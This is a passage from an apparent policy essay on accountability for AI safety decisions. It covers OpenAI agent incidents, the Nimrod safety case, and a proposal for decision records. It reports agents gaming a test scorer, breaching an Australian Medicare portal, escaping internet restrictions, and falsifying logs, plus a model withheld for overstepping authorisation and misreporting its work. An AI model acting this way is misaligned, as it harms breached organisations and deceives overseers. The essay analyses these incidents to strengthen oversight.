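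The report has one paragraph on the board's role. It states that the investigation and the repairs went through OpenAI's "established safety governance processes", then describes in general terms what the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee do. It does not say when the committee first heard about the incident or whether it asked for anything to stop, so outsiders cannot tell whether the directors were closely involved.

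METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not have answered these questions. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and most of their work covered 7 to 13 July. The company's own investigation and planned reforms were outside their scope.

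OpenAI could also redact non-public information. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that it took into account the risk that companies might stop inviting outside investigators when drafting the report.

The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and step-by-step reasoning, and they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. There is no comparable public record of the reasoning of whoever let the test continue on 27 June.

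METR wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says they would need complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved and interviews with staff, among other things. To establish who was responsible, investigators would also need the on-call logs, managers' emails and the committee's minutes.

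### A new rule for stopping tests

OpenAI promised in its August report to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work, isolating systems, notifying victims and restarting, which comes close to admitting that those rights had been unclear. The company also let the staff who receive its most severe alerts end an experiment. It expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

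This is a good rule because the responders need a reason to let an experiment continue, and uncertainty counts in favour of a pause. The night before the Challenger launch, the burden of proof was instead on the engineers who wanted to delay.

An early test of the 30-minute rule came on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. Detection was much faster than in the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI took a week to discover. But if the rule applied to this alert, the run stopped well after the deadline. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool-using work with its most powerful models until it had further precautions in place.

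### The Australian Medicare portal

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and found its next major incident. By 12 August, its security team had recorded a break-in at a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent researching medical spending had got into the portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

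Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI waited 29 days, from 12 August to 10 September, to tell Australia. It then emailed a public inbox for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, where staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September.

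Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Sam Altman about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If Altman knew about the breach at the time, investigators would want to know whether he told Marles. If he did not, the company had held a record of a break-in at a foreign government's website for about three weeks without its chief executive learning of it.

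The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who apologised and said the company's response "was not good enough". Kwon explained that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and that it had learned to notify people even with partial information. It is still unclear who decided to wait or who chose a public inbox.

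Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. This counts in OpenAI's favour because companies alone decided whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

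OpenAI had been much faster with Hugging Face, which it told on the day it made the connection. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it. In the Australian case nobody outside OpenAI knew, so the company risked little in the short term by waiting for more facts. A fixed deadline would help most when nobody outside the company knows about an incident. An email among the tabled documents, citing news reports, shows that by 18 September OpenAI had set itself deadlines. It would publicly report incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it would still decide which incidents were ready.

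In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the breach. It plans to introduce mandatory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents and a regulator that can test models and penalise companies. It will also consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, as American pilots can. As HeadTopics describes them, the recommendations concern future rules and do not establish who at OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI is unlikely to be penalised. Federal police told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

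### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company would withhold the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users accurately about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and misreported what it had done.

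The model improved on earlier ones by being less "lazy" when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within limits. OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion about Hugging Face, where agents facing impossible tasks kept looking for a way to pass.

Jain announced the decision, but OpenAI has not made clear whether its leaders or the board's committee stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, whether anyone argued for releasing it, or what test result would have been good enough.

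Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with OpenAI's decision to scrap the model but thinks no private company should make that decision. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release it, because its developer conference was about to start and some users were promising to switch to Anthropic. Companies that are further behind have even more reason to ignore a bad test result. Jackson wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

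David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replied to such calls that companies should manage the risks themselves, and that the warnings were "becoming a panic". Other opponents fear that restrictions would let China overtake the United States. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model gives Sacks some support, since the company gave up a valuable release without a government order. But one cautious decision is little evidence of how OpenAI, let alone its rivals, would act if the test results were less clear or more money were at stake.

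Jackson's proposal also has a gap. The Medicare breach and most of the Hugging Face attack involved models that OpenAI had not released, so a regulator that only approved releases would have had no say over either. The regulator would also need some power over internal testing, which would be more intrusive because developers test models far more often than they release them.

### Anthropic's own search

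Anthropic also searched its records after OpenAI's announcement. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that it scanned roughly 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later found a fourth. It disclosed the first three before the end of July. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company had found no cases like OpenAI's in Australia.

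The figure of four incidents is not comparable with the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified. OpenAI reviewed billions of training and test runs, and it may have counted less serious events. Each company also decided for itself where to look and what to count.

Anthropic's models reached the internet from a test environment that belonged to another company. As with TSB and its supplier SABIS, an inquiry would ask which manager was responsible for checking the supplier's work, and what that person did besides accept the supplier's word. In this case, the manager had to check that the environment was closed off from the internet.

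In September, Anthropic promised to bring outside evaluators into the company. They might notice a stray agent sooner, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the evaluators could only warn the company, not stop it.

### How far these incidents resemble corporate failures

Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter, according to Cumhuriyet's *OpenAI, Avustralya'da kırılan güveni yeniden kazanmak için çalışacak*, which cites The Guardian. GM's engineers and TSB's computing staff had also given serious problems harmless-sounding labels, which made senior people less likely to hear about them.

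OpenAI wanted to gather more facts, as had Boeing's directors after the first crash and the British officials who oversaw the Post Office. Collecting facts is sensible, but a warning in the meantime could have helped the people at risk.

OpenAI acted much faster than those organisations. GM took about 12 years to recall its cars, while OpenAI made a public admission about eight weeks after the first sighting of forbidden internet access. The known harm was also far smaller. Five weeks after the admission, OpenAI published an unflattering chronology, which few companies have done without being forced to by a court or an inquiry.

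Another difference is that GM's switch stayed as weak as the engineers had left it, while OpenAI's agents built a new message board within days of the company wiping the old one. A decision to continue a test can therefore quickly become unsafe, so its owner has to keep checking it. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel warns that today's safeguards may stop working once agents can understand and plan around them.

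No human directed the agents' individual steps, but people were still responsible because they had decided to switch off safeguards, give the agents shared credentials and restart the tests. The panel's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. A company can assign those practices to a named manager without solving any deep problem in AI.

The AI incidents differ most from the corporate cases in the evidence available. Valukas could search GM's own files, and Boeing's shareholders obtained internal documents before they sued. The public has learned about decisions inside OpenAI and Anthropic largely from the companies themselves, and no statutory inquiry has reported. The agents' transcripts are also imperfect, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of those it checked.

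A US House subcommittee requested a briefing from OpenAI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August. Other states told it to preserve its documents, so the messages staff exchanged on 27 June should still exist if investigators ask for them.

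## What the record of an AI safety decision should contain

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel came into contact with a very hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had already approved the aircraft's safety paperwork. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent review for the government led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that three organisations had failed to deal with this hazard in a document meant to identify it. How this happened matters to anyone who wants AI developers to write down their safety decisions, because those records could fail in the same way.

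### Three approvals for an unfinished document

The document was a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulations required one for military aircraft from September 2002. BAE Systems, the successor to the company that built the Nimrod, did the first two phases of the work. A team at the ministry did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

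BAE left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot pipe, was both. BAE did not tell the others how much work remained, and at handover meetings in 2004 it gave the impression that they could sign the job off. QinetiQ did so without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. It later classed H73 as "Tolerable". (BAE replied that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.)

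Most of the people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a formality. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

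Haddon-Cave found similar problems in other military safety cases. They were too long, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as deadly ones. The people who wrote them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of looking for reasons why it might not be. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the argument. He still considered safety cases invaluable, as long as they were short and the people who used the equipment helped to write them. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014).

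An extra signature on a safety case adds protection if the signer has read the argument and tried to find flaws in it. A signature on the Nimrod's safety case did not prove that the signer had done either. A reader could easily have found the problem, because BAE had labelled the fatal hazard "Open".

### Named duty holders

The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a safety regulator, in response to the review. Its rules require the head of each armed service to appoint "duty holders" by name. Under the authority's *RA 1020*, a duty holder is personally accountable for the risk to life from particular aircraft and should stop routine flying if nobody can show that the risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Duty holders answer to the defence secretary through their own chain, and ordinary commanders may not try to influence their safety decisions.

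The rules also cover what happens when a duty holder is overruled. If a duty holder objects to a budget cut that would delay a repair, for example, the objection goes into the planning papers and the safety case and stays there until someone resolves it. Only a named senior officer or official can overrule it, and that person must take responsibility for the decision in writing. Even then, the duty holder does not have to accept the risk.

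A commander on operations can order flying outside the limits that the duty holder has set, but must be prepared to justify it afterwards. The regulator considers 72 hours the longest reasonable period for exceeding those limits in all but the most exceptional cases. The service must also review the safety case whenever responsibility for it passes to someone else. AI developers could use a similar rule, because their senior staff change jobs often.

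It is hard to say whether duty holders have made flying safer. The MAA External Audit Panel, which checked the reforms, found that duty holders appeared to understand the idea of risk to life, but that the boundary between their responsibilities and those of supporting organisations still needed work. These findings are about people's understanding rather than accidents. Atherton (2014), in a presentation on the new approach, criticised the old safety cases as places where risks "may be deposited and forgotten about". One remedy was a safety statement that the duty holder issues personally. Requiring a personal statement may make people read more carefully, although TSB's chief information officer gave his board one without checking what it was based on.

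### Safety cases for AI

AI researchers took up safety cases well before most companies did. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) starts from the principle that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do so. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) stress that the argument in a safety case must be defensible and specific to a given context. For example, a model might be safe enough to summarise documents but not to run a company's network.

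On 28 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI proposed requiring any developer to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gives early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of incidents in which a model misbehaves. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process.

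OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models develop in complex ways at each new level of ability. That doubt is reasonable, since nobody can reliably predict from a model's design what it will do when it cannot finish a task, whereas engineers can calculate whether a pipe is hot enough to ignite fuel. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the methods for writing AI safety cases as nascent, and leaves open whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology.

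Even an imperfect safety case can show a reviewer which assumptions to question. OpenAI now believes that frontier training should happen without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the closed environment. If they fail, that is decent evidence that the environment is secure. But the test assumes that the attacking models are at least as capable as the one in training, which may not be true if the company is training its most capable model yet. A reviewer who saw this assumption in writing could ask what OpenAI had done about it.

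The EU Code of Practice also requires developers that follow it to explain in their model reports why they went ahead with a release. But a good argument for a release does not identify the person who accepted it or anyone who disagreed. This information belongs in a decision record, which is written before the decision takes effect and sets out the evidence, the objections, the decision owner and the conditions. A safety case may run to hundreds of pages, but the decision record should be short enough for a director to read in full and should refer to the safety case for details.

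### A proposal for recording decisions

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers record every consequential decision before they act on it. Each record would cover five stages:

1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
3. who decided
4. whether anyone could still stop the decision and undo it
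5. what happened afterwards

The challenger's pay and promotion should not depend on the decision going ahead. The record must show whether the decision owner accepted the challenge, overrode it or ignored it. When the objection is logged matters, because a company that logs it after the decision can make it seem to have had a chance of changing the result.

The proposal also asks developers to explain publicly who inside the company can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI systems build new systems faster than people can check them. Each answer needs a named person, the date the arrangement took effect, a number someone else could measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. A company that has never used or tested a stop may say so.

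The requirement for a tested stop is probably the most useful of these, because a company can find out in a drill that its off switch does not work. As the number to record, Rosenbacke and colleagues favour the count of decisions that changed after a challenge. A count of stops is harder to interpret, since frequent stops could mean either that supervisors are alert or that controls earlier in the process are poor.

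The full record would go to a supervisor, an independent team inside the developer with the power to halt certain actions. Developers would pay for these teams through a common fund, so that none paid its own supervisor directly. The public would get a summary confirming that the record exists, with the name of the decision owner, whether anyone challenged the decision, and how it turned out. The challengers' names would stay with the supervisor, so that junior employees could object without harming their careers. The company could withhold other details if it stated why and for how long.

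Each developer would also publish a map of powers, showing who can approve steps such as a large training run or a release, who can override that person, and which body must be told about an override. British banks prepare a similar map for their regulators, but this one would be public. A developer could publish the map and the summaries without anyone else's agreement, while the supervisor would need a contract and eventually a law.

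The proposal is untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older arrangements that resemble parts of it, such as the football referee and the outside auditor, but they present these as illustrations, not as evidence that similar arrangements would work in AI. They also concede that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures will work. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they may benefit if the proposal is adopted.

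### Which decisions need a record

A release is the last of many decisions, and some earlier ones can make it almost inevitable. No company could document hundreds of choices a week with this much care, but a workable rule would cover training runs, internal use, releases, exceptions to safety rules and incidents that staff class as minor.

The rule should cover restarting training runs and dangerous tests as well as starting them. The public still doesn't know who was responsible for restarting OpenAI's cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

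Decisions about internal use need a record because employees may work with a powerful model long before outsiders can. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use their most capable models to automate AI research, with little outside oversight. It identifies information that developers should disclose on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, partly for the private reports that the California, New York and EU rules require. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models but applies to internal ones only in some cases where the risk is that a model will get around oversight. A decision record for internal use should list the systems the model may access and name who approved that access.

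An agent may also keep running after the person who set it up changes jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. A separate system would log what the agent did, because agents in the July incident falsified their own logs.

Exceptions are easy to overlook because each one seems small, as with the six launch waivers before the Challenger accident. The record of each exception should therefore state how many earlier exceptions were made to the same rule, so that readers don't mistake a repeated exception for the first.

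The decision to class an incident as minor may be the most important one to record, because it usually keeps the news from reaching more senior people. Demanding a full record for every odd alert would be unreasonable, but staff could record in a single line who made the decision, why, and what would change that person's mind. Internal auditors could re-examine a random sample of these decisions each month. At OpenAI, a searchable line from the team that saw an improvised message board in May might have helped the staff who found one on 27 June.

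### An invented release decision

This example is invented. A developer called Fernhill has built an agent that does office work, such as answering emails, booking travel and paying invoices. Joan Pryce, the chief product officer, has the authority to release it and wants to offer it to all 40,000 of the company's business customers. When the agent acts on its own, Fernhill's policy allows at most 1 unauthorised action, such as paying an invoice that nobody had approved, per 1,000 tasks. Testers gave the agent 1,000 tasks and found no unauthorised actions.

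Completing 1,000 test tasks without an unauthorised action gives good reason to think that the agent's true rate is below 3 in 1,000, but it does not show that the rate is below the permitted 1 in 1,000. An agent with a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still produce a clean result about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). At twice that rate, it would do so about 14 percent of the time. The chance falls to 5 percent only when the true rate is about 3 in 1,000, a figure statisticians call the 95 percent upper bound.

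Fernhill would need about 3,000 tasks with no unauthorised actions to show that the agent meets the limit at the same level of confidence. If the testers found one unauthorised action in 3,000 tasks, the upper bound would be about 1.6 in 1,000 and the agent would not pass. It would need about 4,750 tasks with only one such action to pass. The testers should choose the number of tasks in advance, since they could otherwise keep testing until the result looked good.

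The tasks must also be independent, because repeating 30 tasks 100 times each would provide much less information than running 3,000 different tasks. And they must be representative of what customers will ask for, including badly worded requests and tasks that the agent cannot complete. Even then, a model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it would for a customer.

This is the record that Fernhill makes:

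| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Offer the agent to all 40,000 business customers from 1 February 2027 |
| Evidence | The testing team ran 1,000 tasks and found no unauthorised actions. The 95 percent upper bound is about 3 per 1,000. The limit is 1 per 1,000, so the tests do not show that the agent meets it |
| Objection | Martin Oakes, test engineer, 18 January: "We don't know that it's within the limit. Customers will let it pay invoices, and we may not get the money back." |
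| Owner's written answer | "I accept this and withdraw the full release. I approve a trial in which customers confirm every action. Martin expects busy people to click 'confirm' without reading, and I agree, so payments and deletions stay switched off." |
| Decision owner | Joan Pryce, chief product officer, 22 January |
| Conditions | No more than 200 customers. People outside the product team choose and run 3,000 new test tasks. The trial stops if the agent takes any action that a customer has not confirmed |
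| Stop | The engineer on duty can switch off the agent without asking anyone. Internal audit watched a test on 20 January, which took 11 minutes. Nobody can recall emails that the agent has already sent |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027. Customers lose access that day unless Pryce signs a new record |
| Notice | The board's safety committee received this record on 22 January, ten days before the trial, and can hold the trial |
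| Outcome | Blank until the review on 31 March |

Pryce may still have made the wrong decision, since a customer could, for example, confirm an email that leaks a secret. But a later investigator would know what she had read, what she had changed in response to Oakes and why she thought the trial was safe enough. If she had gone ahead with the full release, the directors would have received Oakes's objection and her reason for overriding it while they could still act.

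The expiry date keeps a trial from becoming a permanent product without anyone deciding that it should. It also forces Pryce to look at the new test results, because doing nothing would end the customers' access.

A director might also ask whether the limit is strict enough. If each of the 40,000 customers gave the agent 25 tasks a day, it would carry out a million tasks a day and could take 1,000 unauthorised actions a day while still meeting the limit. Some of these might be harmless, such as booking the wrong seat on a train, but Fernhill would probably want a much lower limit for payments. Setting the limit was also a safety decision, and it needs its own record.

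### Lawsuits, privilege and guarded writing

A company's lawyers will object that such a record gives anyone who sues a signed and dated list of warnings. In a lawsuit, the plaintiffs would probably cite Oakes's objection first. But Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that thorough documentation lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. They cite research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records can reduce liability and make insurance easier to get.

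American courts can judge negligence by what was reasonable, even if most of an industry did something else. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner fell short of the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, although many tugboats lacked one. An AI developer should therefore not count on the defence that its rivals kept no records either.

Statements by judges and insurers to researchers are some evidence, but they don't show how a jury would react to an overridden warning in a case where people had died. The design helps a company that answered its critics properly. It also exposes one that ignored them, which is part of its purpose. It does less for a company that overrode an objection for good reasons and turned out to be wrong, because that company might have done better in court with no record at all. The design therefore only partly answers the legal objection to keeping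 records.

A company might also send every record through its lawyers so that it can claim legal privilege, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court. Privilege generally protects the advice but not the underlying facts, such as a test result. Engineers should write the record as an ordinary business document, and the lawyers should keep their advice in a separate file. Separating the two would deal with this objection fairly well. It would also make it safer to show the record to an outside supervisor, since sharing legal advice with an outsider can forfeit the privilege.

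Guarded writing is a harder problem. GM's staff became wary of the word "stalls", and people at an AI developer could learn to avoid "unauthorised". Fixed fields help, because it is hard to be vague about a test result when the limit appears beside it. Objectors should also write their own entries. But no form can prevent managers from settling a dispute off the record and then recording that everyone agreed.

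A long run of records without objections should therefore worry a board. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention an old rabbinic rule that freed a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The reasoning was that a court where no judge found anything to say for the defendant had stopped looking.

### Box-ticking and blame

The Nimrod's safety case is the best evidence that people can fill in a careful-looking form without thinking about it. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in Japan's nuclear industry before Fukushima, which complied formally while engaging in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

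Counting the decisions that changed after a challenge would help show whether reviewers are doing their job, but managers could inflate the number. Pryce could have proposed a release to 40,000 customers knowing that she would settle for a trial with 200. A better check would be to send reviewers a practice record with a deliberate mistake, such as 1,000 clean tests presented as proof that an agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and count how many notice it. Airport security managers test their staff similarly, with fake weapons. Keeping a record does not alone resolve the objection about box-ticking, because somebody still has to test the argument.

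Naming an owner also makes it easier to find a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by having reviewers judge the decision, not its outcome. Reviewers would ask whether the owner disclosed the evidence, admitted the uncertainty, answered the critic's warning in writing and did not retaliate. The record also names the people who supplied the evidence, so the owner need not take the blame for a test someone else did badly.

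This protects a careful owner reasonably well, but it may also encourage people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to surgeons who keep their mortality rates low by refusing the sickest patients. A company could also name a decision owner with no real power to refuse a proposal. A board committee could guard against this by asking each decision owner for the last proposal they turned down.

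### Secrecy and speed

A full record could help a rival or a hacker, since it might describe a model's weaknesses in detail. Giving the full version to a supervisor and publishing only a summary would remove most of this risk. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no frontier developer that has described who outside the company can stop anything, so the supervisor they have in mind does not yet exist. For now, the full record would have to go to the board committee and any regulator entitled to see it, and the public would have to trust the company's summary. Publishing a map of powers carries a smaller risk, which is that outsiders would learn whom to pressure.

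Writing a record like Fernhill's might take a day, though developers will also complain that records slow them down. The extra 2,000 or more test tasks would take longer, but the company would need them to check its own limit even without a record. OpenAI has already accepted larger burdens for safety. Its expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and its tighter security caused significant delays to research.

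Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review that it had specified in advance. The time a review takes is not a reliable measure of its quality. But if a company keeps starting new models while serious questions about the last one remain open, it builds up what they call "review debt". The company should decide in advance which questions it must answer before the next step, so that it does not have to argue about this when a launch is already late.

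The company should require a record before an activity continues or restarts, but never before it stops. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts already works in roughly this way. In an emergency, staff should be able to shut down a dangerous test without filling in a form first, and write up the reasons the next day.
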